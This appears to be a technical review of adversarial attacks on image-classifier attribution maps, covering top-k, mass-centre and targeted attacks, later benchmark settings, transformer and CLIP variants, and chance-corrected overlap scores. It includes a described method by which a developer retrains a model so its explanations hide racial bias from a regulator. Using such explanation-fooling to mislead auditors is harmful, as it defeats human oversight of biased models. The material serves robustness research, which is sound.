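# Top-k attribution attacks and rank correlation as tests of whether image explanations are fragile

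## Attribution maps and what it means to call one fragile

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the colour values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "malignant". The label with the highest score is its prediction. The network computes these scores using millions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell by reading the weights why a particular picture got its label. An attribution map partly explains the result by giving every pixel (or every colour value) a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture. A doctor may take a diagnosis more seriously if the bright pixels lie on a lesion, while a developer who sees them on a hospital's watermark has probably found a bug.

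Both uses assume that pictures that look the same will have maps that look much the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; conference version 2019) challenged that assumption. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits that paper as the first to propose an adversarial attack on explanations. The 2017 paper covers three attribution methods that score pixels, and later work has mostly kept to them.

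### How the maps are computed

The oldest of these methods is the simple gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for class c were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score:

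$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

A pixel therefore ranks high if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot. This is the score before the softmax, the network's last step, which turns scores into probabilities. A class's probability can also rise because other classes' scores fall. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest magnitude. Computing the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network.

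A derivative gives the slope at only one point, so it can miss an input's contribution where the network's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the simple gradient assigns x zero attribution, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

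Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, typically a black one. The method moves in a straight line from baseline to image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

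Here F is the output under study. In the toy example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives x an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). This equality follows from a property of integrated gradients called completeness, which means that the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the baseline has a score near zero, the map in effect divides the image's whole score among its pixels. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line and can use completeness to check that it took enough points.

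The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, for instance, a pixel that is black in the image gets zero attribution however the network uses it, because x − x′ is zero there. Ghorbani and colleagues used mean images as baselines, while Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, used black, so two papers can both report "integrated gradients" but compute different maps. Proofs for several sets of axioms show that only the straight-line formula satisfies each set. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the formula still depends on assumptions.

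DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also starts from a comparison image, called the reference. It runs the network on both images, records how much each neuron's activation differs between them, and passes the difference in output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The shares must add up to the difference in output, a requirement much like completeness. At a nonlinear step with one input, the usual rule (the Rescale rule) multiplies by Δy/Δx, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. This is the slope of a chord, whereas the simple gradient uses the slope of a tangent. In the toy example, with a reference of 0, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½ and the attribution for x is 1, the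 same as with integrated gradients.

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but it can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function if their internal wiring differs. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks that each take two inputs.

### Absolute values and normalisation

Raw attributions can be negative, and their overall size varies from image to image. Before comparing two maps, Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the total. For the simple gradient, with d the number of input values, the map becomes

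$$I(x)_j = \frac{|\nabla_x S(x)_j|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\nabla_x S(x)_i|}$$

and the other two methods get the same treatment. The division removes changes in overall brightness. Take a three-pixel map with scores 6, 3 and 1. If a change to the image halves all of them, the normalised map is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 both before and after, which seems right, as the pixels still matter in the same proportions. Division by a positive number never alters the order of the pixels, so it makes no difference to a measure that looks only at ranks. It matters for the attacker's search: without it, a program told to lower the scores of the top pixels could succeed by dimming the entire map.

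Taking the absolute value is a more drastic step because it changes the order of the pixels. It treats a pixel that counts strongly against a label as just as important as one that counts strongly for it. The simple gradient was read this way from the start, since Simonyan and colleagues wanted to know how sensitive the score is to each pixel. With integrated gradients, taking the absolute value discards more of the meaning. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving meaning to an attribution's size and sign, and completeness no longer holds once the minus signs are removed. Sundararajan and colleagues show a map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, in which the edges of the lesions get positive scores and their interiors negative ones. The absolute version shows both as important, and it would stay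 the same if a perturbation flipped every sign in the original map.

### The definition of fragility

Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if, for a given image, somebody can produce a second image that a viewer cannot tell from the first, that gets the same label from the network, and that has a substantially different map. They write the search for such an image as a constrained maximisation over the perturbation δ, the amounts added to the image's colour values:

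$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{Prediction}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{Prediction}(x)$$

D is a dissimilarity function, a number that grows as the two maps come apart. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

The first constraint is the perturbation budget ε, which limits ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single value in the image. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. The budget stands in for the requirement that the original and altered images be indistinguishable, and how well it does so depends on its size. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) uses 8/255 for photographs of flowers but 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten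 digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white, which is hard to call imperceptible.

The second constraint requires only that the predicted label stay the same, so a perturbation could lower the model's confidence in "malignant" from 99 to 60 per cent and still be admissible.

Whether such a perturbation exists depends on the shape of the function the network computes. For a linear model, the simple gradient is the same at every image, so no perturbation can change the map. By contrast, Shrikumar and colleagues describe a single ReLU that outputs zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises with slope 1. Between 9.99 and 10.01, the output changes by only 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. A deep network contains many such kinks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour,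 2026) still treats the model's curvature around the image as the main reason gradient-based maps are sensitive.

### Attacks on the label, the map and the weights

Attacks on explanations borrow their tools from an older field, and the names overlap enough to mislead. Baniecki and Biecek put the different attacks into one notation, which in words comes to this:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What stays the same | What moves |
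| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the prediction | one image, slightly | the model | the label |
| On the explanation, through the image | one image, slightly | the model and the label | the map |
| On the explanation, through the weights | the model | the images and, nearly, the predictions | the maps for many images |

An attack on the prediction produces the familiar adversarial example, such as a picture that still looks like a dog but that the network labels as something else. Fragility, as Ghorbani and colleagues use the term, concerns the middle row, and so does the top-k attack. This attack searches within the budget for an image whose map gives as little weight as possible to the k pixels that originally scored highest.

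Tampering with the weights requires a different kind of attacker, one who can change the model. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a hypothetical developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer retrains the model slightly, with a penalty that pushes attribution away from the sensitive features, and gives the regulator a model that is about as accurate as before and just as biased, but whose explanations hide the bias. One variant of the method, "Top-k fooling", differs from the top-k attack because it lowers the scores of the top pixels by changing the model rather than the images.

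Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the attack through the image with a medical example. A network labels a pathology image malignant, and the map highlights one section of the tissue, which the doctor then examines or biopsies. Someone who can alter the image imperceptibly could move the highlight elsewhere without changing the correct diagnosis. The attack would be hard to notice because the label is still right.

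This attacker doesn't need to be able to change the model but does need its architecture and weights, in effect a private copy. The search follows the gradient of D with respect to the image, and for the simple gradient method the map is itself made of gradients, so the attacker has to differentiate twice. Baniecki and Biecek note that later methods work without access to the model. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) calls an attacker who can modify the input but not the network the more realistic one, which may be true compared with Heo's dishonest developer. Still, the medical scenario requires someone who has a copy of the hospital's model, can slip in an altered scan, and wants the diagnosis to stay the same while the needle goes to the wrong place. Ghorbani and colleagues have a second reason for concern that involves no attacker. Measurement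 biases, say from a different scanner, can also cause small systematic changes, and a scientist who draws conclusions from the map would want them to hold despite those changes.

The standard defence for predictions is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate it as a contest between two optimisations:

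$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is for an image x with true label y, and θ is the weights. The inner part searches for the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most, by taking many small steps along the gradient and clipping the result back into the budget. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model labels even this worst case correctly. The formula has no term for the attribution map, so if adversarial training also steadies the map, that is a by-product. Kamath and colleagues therefore use separate terms, "adversarial robustness" for the predictions and "attributional robustness" for the maps.

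### What counts as substantially different

Whether two maps are "substantially different" is harder to test than whether a perturbation stays within budget or the label changes. Ghorbani and colleagues leave D unspecified in the general formula and suggest, as one example, counting how many of the top k pixels drop out of the top k. Most papers since have reported that count as top-k intersection, along with a rank correlation over the whole map, often Kendall's tau. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses the mean squared error between two maps and counts an attack as successful once the error reaches a chosen threshold. Heo and colleagues set their thresholds for success empirically.

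These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of maps. Suppose one perturbation moves the highlight on a picture of a dog from the left ear to the right ear, and another moves it from the dog to the grass behind. In both cases, every one of the brightest pixels may have lost its place, so a count of lost pixels would give the two perturbations the same score. Yet the first map still highlights the dog, and it is unclear whether it should count as substantially different from the original.

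## The top-k attack step by step

The number of top pixels that lose their place is easy to compute, but most small changes to an image don't alter it, so an attacker cannot use it to tell whether a change helped. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore have their program track the total score of the original top pixels. If that total keeps falling while the scores of other pixels rise, some of the original pixels should eventually drop out of the top k.

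### Algorithm 1

The attacker begins with an image x, a network with fixed weights, an attribution method, a perturbation budget ε, a step size α and a number of iterations P. The program then does the following:

1. It computes the normalised map I(x) and records the positions of the k largest scores. This is the top-k set B, and it stays fixed for the rest of the attack.
2. It defines the dissimilarity between x and any candidate image z as minus the sum of z's scores on B:

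$$D(x, z) = -\sum_{i \in B} I(z)_i$$

3. Starting from x⁰ = x, it moves the image along the sign of D's gradient:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla D(x, x^{p-1})\big)$$

4. It clips the result: any colour value that is now more than ε away from its original value goes back to the limit.
5. After P rounds of steps 3 and 4, it looks through all the images it has made, throws out those with a changed label, and returns the one with the largest D.

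Because the step uses only the gradient's sign, every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α, whatever the gradient's size. This suits the budget, which limits each value separately. Moving one value less doesn't let another move further, so the best small step moves every value by the full amount in the direction that helps the attack.

The label does not affect the search until step 5. D has no term for it, so the image can move into another class and back. The last image may also not be the best one, because D can fall as well as rise with a fixed step size.

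Because the normalised scores add up to 1, any weight B loses must go elsewhere in the map, but the top-k attack's objective does not depend on where.

### A worked example with four pixels

Take a model that sees four pixels and computes the class score

$$S(x) = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac12 (x_3 + x_4)^2$$

The derivative with respect to either of the first two pixels is x₁ + x₂, and with respect to either of the last two it is x₃ + x₄. At x = (0.55, 0.55, 0.5, 0.5), the simple gradient is (1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0). Dividing by the total, 4.2, gives the normalised map (0.262, 0.262, 0.238, 0.238). With k = 2, the top-k set B consists of the first two pixels, whose normalised values sum to 0.524.

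To reduce that share, an attacker has to darken the first pair and brighten the second, so the signs are (−, −, +, +). This is what happens as the change to each pixel grows towards a budget of 0.1:

| Change to each pixel | Raw score, first pair | Raw score, second pair | Share of weight on B | Top-2 intersection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.524 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.505 | 100% |
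| 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.495 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.429 | 0% |

The two pairs swap places just after 0.025, a quarter of the budget. At the full budget, S has risen from 1.105 to 1.125. If the only rival label has a constant score of 1, the predicted label stays the same and its lead over the rival grows slightly.

The signs (+, −, +, −) use the same budget but turn the image into (0.65, 0.45, 0.6, 0.4). The pairs still add up to 1.1 and 1.0, so the map and the score don't change. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to changes of this size, five rank the second pair first.

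### Why the attack lowers a sum

The last column of the table shows that the overlap count stays at 100 per cent, drops to 0 at one point, and remains there. Its derivative is zero on both sides of the drop and undefined at the drop itself, so at the original image it gives the attack no direction in which to change the pixels. The share of weight on B starts falling with the first change, so the attacker optimises that share instead. It is a surrogate objective, a differentiable quantity optimised in place of a measure with no useful gradient.

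The perturbation that most reduces the surrogate, B's share of the weight, can leave the top-k intersection that papers report unchanged. Suppose a map has the scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and k is 2, so that B holds 0.70 of the weight. One perturbation produces the map (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24). B's share falls to 0.52, but its two pixels are still the top two. Another produces (0.58, 0.12, 0.16, 0.14). B's share is still 0.70, but the second pixel has dropped to last place and the intersection is 50 per cent. Given these two candidates, Algorithm 1 returns the first, although its intersection is still 100 per cent.

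*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by changing which image the attack returns. The search still follows the gradient of the surrogate sum, but at the end the attack returns the candidate whose map shares the fewest top-k pixels with the original map. The candidates include the unperturbed image. This version omits the label check, so a fragility attack in the earlier sense would need to restore it. The paper uses the attack as a comparison for its own method, CORGI, which computes how large a perturbation must be before it can alter the top-k set.

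Replacing the sum with an objective closer to the measure of interest does not always strengthen the attack. Kamath and colleagues tried an objective that counts a top pixel as kept if it moves to a neighbouring position, expecting a stronger attack on measures that allow the same shift. The new attack was weaker than the original on both top-k intersection and the measure that allows such shifts. They concluded that attacking such measures may need fundamentally different ideas.

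### Second derivatives, and why ReLU has to go

For the simple gradient, whose map already consists of derivatives, step 3 needs second derivatives: how much the slope at one pixel changes when another pixel changes. The matrix of all of these is the Hessian, H. Write T for the sum of the absolute derivatives, sᵢ for the sign of the derivative at pixel i, and m for the share of weight on B. The product and quotient rules then give

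$$\nabla D = H v, \qquad v_i = \frac{s_i}{T}\,\big(m - [\,i \in B\,]\big)$$

where [i ∈ B] is 1 for pixels in the top-k set and 0 for the rest. The vector v is negative on B and positive elsewhere (if all derivatives are positive), and H translates these wishes about slopes into changes to pixels. In the four-pixel example, H links each pixel to itself and its partner with a 1 and to the other pair with a 0. The formula gives (−0.227, −0.227, 0.249, 0.249), which has the signs that the example used.

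For an image with 150,000 colour values, H would have over 20 billion entries, but the program only has to compute the product Hv. It can do this by differentiating through the backward pass that computed the map.

Most of the networks under attack use ReLU, which makes H useless. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function in each. The slopes are constant inside a region, so every second derivative is zero, ∇D is zero, and the attack never changes the image. The slopes change only at the borders between regions, often by a lot, but a derivative taken inside a region doesn't capture these jumps.

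Ghorbani and colleagues get around this by swapping ReLU for softplus while they compute the gradient:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^{z})$$

Like ReLU, softplus is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones, but it bends gradually in between. Its second derivative is ¼ at z = 0 and still about 0.02 at z = 4. This spreads each jump in the slope over a range of inputs, so the gradient of D can point towards a border the image has not yet reached. The attacker builds the perturbed image on this smoothed copy of the network and then uses it against the original. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the attack carries over, although this isn't guaranteed because the two networks have somewhat different maps.

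The gradient that the attack follows vanishes completely only when the explanation is the simple gradient. An integrated-gradients score also contains the distance between the pixel and its baseline, and DeepLIFT uses the slopes of chords, which can vary even where a ReLU's own slope is constant. Gu and colleagues attack class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance for the predicted class. They used softplus even though such a map contains no derivatives and can be attacked with a single differentiation.

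### Moving the centre or choosing the destination

The other two attacks in Algorithm 1 keep the same loop and change only D. The mass-centre attack treats the map as a sheet of uneven weight and tries to move its balance point as far as possible:

$$D(x, z) = \lVert C(z) - C(x) \rVert_2, \qquad C(z) = \sum_{i,j} I(z)_{i,j}\,(i, j)$$

The centre-of-mass attack shifts the centre of the highlighted area because a viewer's attention often goes there. The top-k attack ignores position, so the two measures can give very different results. In the four-pixel example, if the pixels lie in a row at positions 1 to 4, the centre of mass moves only from 2.45 to 2.64, while the top-2 intersection falls from 100 per cent to 0. A few very distant pixels can also move the centre a long way without displacing many of the top k.

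Taken literally, the mass-centre formula has no gradient at the original image, where the attack starts. The distance there is zero, and the length of a vector is not differentiable at zero, so a working program needs a small adjustment to take the first step.

In the targeted attack, the attacker picks a region A of the image and maximises the sum of the scores inside it. Using a picture of a trailer truck and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck for all three attribution methods, and the network still labelled the picture a trailer truck. The top-k attack is a special case of the targeted attack because the scores add up to 1, so lowering the total score in B is the same as targeting every pixel outside B.

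A targeted attack probably matters most to someone with a specific deception in mind, such as an attacker who wants a doctor to put a needle in the wrong place. But it is awkward to evaluate across many images because each image needs its own target. Ghorbani and colleagues report no averages for it.

### The 2019 experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the main experiment on SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network from 2016, pretrained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They randomly chose 512 images that the network classified correctly. For each image, they computed maps with the simple gradient, integrated gradients (with 100 points on the line) and DeepLIFT, and attacked each map for 300 iterations with a step size of 0.5. With a budget of 8, a colour value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 16 steps, so most of the iterations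 rearrange the perturbation within the budget.

They measured the damage with the top-1000 intersection and with Spearman's rho, the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. The top-k and mass-centre attacks did about equally well on both measures, and far better than random noise of the same size. At a budget of 8, even the noise left less than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels in place on average. No image changed its label, because the algorithm discards any that do. The network's confidence also hardly changed, although the algorithm does not enforce this.

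Ghorbani and colleagues judged that the mass-centre attack changed the look of the maps more than the other attack did, and that the distance the centre moved matched their impression of the change better than either of the two standard measures. The two attacks scored nearly the same on those measures despite the visible difference, which is evidence against the measures.

Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, whether the measure was top-1,000 overlap, rank correlation or movement of the centre. A likely reason is that the attacker controls only one end of the line from baseline to image. The perturbation is half as large halfway along the line and almost zero near the baseline. Averaging over 100 points also dilutes any single jump in the gradient. A smaller test on 100 images suggested that the attack also works on Deep Taylor Decomposition, which does not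 use gradients directly.

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, using their own small network, which had reached 73 per cent accuracy. The methods ranked similarly, with integrated gradients again the most robust, but the maps were less fragile overall. The researchers take this as support for their analysis of the Hessian, which predicts that images with more dimensions are easier to attack. But the two experiments differed in more than image size. The network was different, and k = 100 covers about a tenth of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas k = 1,000 covers only about 2 per cent of an ImageNet image. When the top k pixels make up a larger share of the image, more of them are likely to stay in the top k whatever the attack does.

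Kamath and colleagues later repeated the attacks on SqueezeNet for the simple gradient and integrated gradients. The top-1000 intersection again fell steeply as the budget grew.

### The settings in later papers

The top-k attack later became a standard test for defences. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to keep their integrated-gradients maps steady and used the attack to test whether this had worked. Kamath and colleagues reused their settings for the four smaller datasets. The table lists the main variants. Budgets and step sizes are on the 0–255 scale unless the entry gives another. The last column divides the budget by the step size to give the number of steps in one direction that takes a colour value to its limit.

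| Paper and images | k in the attack | Budget ε | Step α | Iterations | Runs per image | Steps to the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 | up to 8 | 0.5 | 300 | 1 | 16 |
| Chen and colleagues, MNIST digits | 200 | 0.3 (scale 0–1) | 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| Chen and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100 | 0.1 (scale 0–1) | 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 10 |
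| Chen and colleagues, GTSRB traffic signs | 100 | 8 | 1 | 50 | 3 | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Flower photographs | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 100 | 3 | 8 |
| Gu and colleagues, GTSRB traffic signs | 15 | varies (scale 0–1) | ε/10 | 300 | 1 | 10 |
| Kamath and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 | up to 8 | 1 | 100 | 3 | 8 |

The top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues therefore varies from paper to paper. Even on the same network and photographs, Kamath and colleagues took a third as many steps as the original attack, each twice as large.

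Algorithm 1 has no random element, but Chen and colleagues found that its results varied between runs because graphics processors working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences grew over the run. They therefore attacked every image three times and kept the result with the lowest Kendall's tau, which compares the order of all pairs of pixels. This makes the attack stronger than a single run would be. Because Kendall's tau measures change across the whole ranking, the chosen result may not have the lowest top-k intersection of the three.

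Puzzlingly, their appendix calls the attack the top-k attack but gives Kendall's tau as the dissimilarity function D. Tau depends only on the order of the pixels, so it has the same gradient problem as the overlap count, and the search could hardly have followed it. They probably used the usual sum to guide the search and tau to choose among the results, much as Gu and colleagues used the overlap.

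The attack can also use a different k from the measurement. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues attacked the top 200 pixels but reported the intersection of the top 100. Part of the attack therefore went toward displacing the pixels ranked 101 to 200, which does not lower the reported intersection.

With these settings, the attack on ordinarily trained networks left 54 per cent of the top set in place for traffic signs and 8 per cent for flowers. Gu and colleagues used CAM on a single "no entry" sign and needed a budget of only 0.002 to displace one of the top 15 positions, and 0.07 to displace 12.

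### Transformers, and attacks without gradients

All of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks both a transformer, ViT-B16, and a convolutional network, ResNet-18, in one step and without the attacker computing any gradients. The attacker only needs to submit images and get back predictions and attribution maps.

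The attack borrows pixels from another picture. Suppose the model labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat". The attacker takes the image that the model most confidently calls a cat, asks for its attribution map, and picks out the colour values with the highest positive scores. The attacker then blends these into the dog photograph at the same positions:

$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

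Here x̄ is the cat picture and α is now the strength of the blend rather than a step size. All other values stay as they are. Pesce and colleagues tried α from 0.03 to 0.15. A blend can move a value by at most α times the full range, so 0.03 keeps every change below 8 on the 0–255 scale, about the budget of the earlier papers, while 0.15 allows changes of up to 38. Their "top-k" is the share of the cat picture's positive features that the attacker injects, from 1 to 80 per cent, and is unrelated to the top-k set of the map under attack.

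With α at 0.03 and a tenth of the features injected, the attack changed the simple gradient map by about 50 per cent on both models. Gaussian noise with the same settings changed it by 40 per cent on ResNet-18 and 24 per cent on ViT-B16. The attack therefore disturbed the transformer's maps much more than noise did, even though the transformer's predictions moved less than ResNet-18's. On ResNet-18, the attack's advantage over noise is small and sometimes negative. With DeepLIFT SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference images, noise did more damage at every blend strength when the attacker injected 5 per cent of the features or fewer, which are the settings that would be hardest to notice.

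By Pesce and colleagues' measure, a map has "changed by 50 per cent" when the absolute differences between it and the original add up to half the size of the original. They do not use ranks or normalise each map first, so a perturbation that merely doubled every score would count as a change of 100 per cent. In the four-pixel example, the raw scores go from (1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0) to (0.9, 0.9, 1.2, 1.2), a change of only 19 per cent, yet the top-2 intersection drops to zero. The figures for eXIAA therefore show that the maps changed, but nobody can convert them into a top-k intersection or compare them with the results from 2019.

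Other recent work on transformers uses different measures. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, assesses five kinds of heatmap under an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, partly by measuring how well the heatmaps can be used to segment images.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, come closer to the top-k attack. They attack CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space and labels a picture with the nearest text. Its explanation map scores each patch of the picture by its similarity to a text. Their attack, X-Shift, takes signed gradient steps like Algorithm 1, but it makes the patches more similar to a text that the attacker chooses, such as "ground" for a picture of a bench. Its objective also includes a term for the label, so it tries to preserve the prediction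 throughout the search instead of checking it at the end. They call the attack "grey-box" because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs gradients, which in practice requires a working copy of the model.

Their main score is the intersection over union of the top patches before and after the attack, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. This score is lower than top-k intersection unless the overlap is complete or zero. If the intersection over union is J, the share of top patches that survive is 2J/(1 + J). Their averages for three versions of CLIP and three collections of images run from 0.45 to 0.87, so roughly 62 to 93 per cent of the top patches stay in place. That is mild compared with the earlier attacks on pixels. But the maps are far coarser, with a grid of only 7 by 7 patches, so each patch the attack displaces covers a sizeable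 piece of the picture.

It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from X-Shift's explanation term, the part of the attack that targets the explanation. Babadi and Karimipour ran the attack with and without this term, and they write that the map barely moved without it. But they report an intersection over union of 0.79 for the full attack and 0.72 without the term, and a lower value means that more of the top patches changed.

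## Top-k intersection and the overlap expected by chance

On a grid of 49 patches, two unrelated maps will share some of their top patches by chance. The size of this overlap partly determines whether 62 per cent is a low share of surviving patches. The same is true of pixels, and the overlap expected by chance varies greatly between published experiments. A score of 30 per cent is about fifteen times the chance level in one experiment and slightly below it in another.

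### What the score counts

Kamath and colleagues write Sₖ for the k positions with the largest attributions in the original map and Tₖ for the same set in the perturbed map. Top-k intersection is the size of the shared set divided by k:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ intersection} = \frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

Ghorbani and colleagues chose top-k intersection because people often care only about the most important features. The score depends only on which positions are in the two top-k sets. If k is 1,000, a pixel that falls from first place to 1,000th counts as kept, while one that falls from 1,000th to 1,001st counts as lost, just as if it had fallen to last place.

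The definition also needs a rule for ties. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero, and a thin handwritten 1 may have fewer than 100 non-black pixels. Its top-100 set then has to include some black pixels, and how the program sorts them determines which ones.

### The chance level and the floor

Suppose a map has d positions and the perturbed map has nothing to do with the original, so that Tₖ is a random choice of k positions. Each position in Sₖ then has a probability of k/d of being in Tₖ as well. There are k such positions, so the expected number in both sets is k × k/d, and dividing by k gives

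$$\text{chance level} = \frac{k}{d}$$

The overlap between two unrelated maps varies around this value with a standard deviation of (1 − k/d)/√(d − 1), which is less than one percentage point for large images.

The lowest possible score can be above zero. Two sets of k positions cover 2k − |Sₖ ∩ Tₖ| different positions between them, and this cannot exceed d. The overlap is therefore at least 2k − d, which gives

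$$\text{floor} = \frac{\max(0,\; 2k - d)}{k}$$

If a map has ten positions and k is 8, any two top-8 sets share at least six positions, so no attack can push the score below 75 per cent.

The last two columns of this table are arithmetic from the image sizes and the values of k in the published experiments:

| Images | Positions ranked (d) | k | Chance level | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
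| ImageNet | 51,529 pixels | 1,000 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Flower | 16,384 pixels | 1,000 | 6.1% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1,024 pixels | 100 | 9.8% | 0% |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 784 pixels | 100 | 12.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 colour values | 1,000 | 32.6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, if the map ranked pixels | 1,024 pixels | 1,000 | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The CIFAR-10 rows refer to Wang and Kong's experiment, which used a k of 1,000 on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They must have ranked the 3,072 colour values, three for each pixel, rather than the 1,024 pixels. If they had ranked pixels, any two maps would have shared at least 976 of their top 1,000, or 97.6 per cent, but their ordinarily trained model scored 46.71 per cent under attack and their best defended model scored 80.26 per cent.

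The other rows follow Kamath and colleagues, who define the measure over pixel positions. Ranking colour values instead would reduce the chance level to a third, 0.6 per cent for ImageNet and 2.0 per cent for Flower. A paper therefore needs to state both k and d so that readers can work out the chance level.

### Equal percentages with different meanings

Wang and Kong's ordinarily trained models kept 32.21 per cent of the top set on MNIST and 46.71 per cent on CIFAR-10, which makes the CIFAR-10 maps look sturdier. But unrelated maps would score 12.8 per cent on MNIST and 32.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. One way to put the two on a common scale is to subtract the chance level and divide by the most that a map could score above it:

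$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{observed} - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

A corrected score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means complete overlap. The score is 0.22 for MNIST and 0.21 for CIFAR-10, so the apparent advantage of the CIFAR-10 maps disappears after the correction.

*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) applies this kind of correction in genomics, where researchers check whether attributions fall on known binding sites in DNA. The idea comes from the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. Across 268 proteins, the chance level varied by a factor of 3.6, and correcting for it changed some published conclusions. In the image experiments above, the chance level varies by a factor of almost 17.

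The correction also changes what a very low score means. Chen and colleagues report 8 per cent for flowers, which means that about 81 of the top 1,000 pixels remain in the top 1,000 after the attack. Two unrelated maps would share about 61. Kamath and colleagues list the same attack settings but got 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the chance level. The two papers agree to within a percentage point on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so it is unclear why they differ on flowers and whether the attack brings flower maps down to chance.

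An average overlap near chance would not prove that the maps had become unrelated, either, because the attack can push the overlap below the level expected for two random maps. Chen and colleagues show a picture of a windflower for which the attack left only one of the top 1,000 pixels (0.1 per cent) in place, about eight standard deviations below chance. An average of 8 per cent could therefore combine some images far below chance with others well above it.

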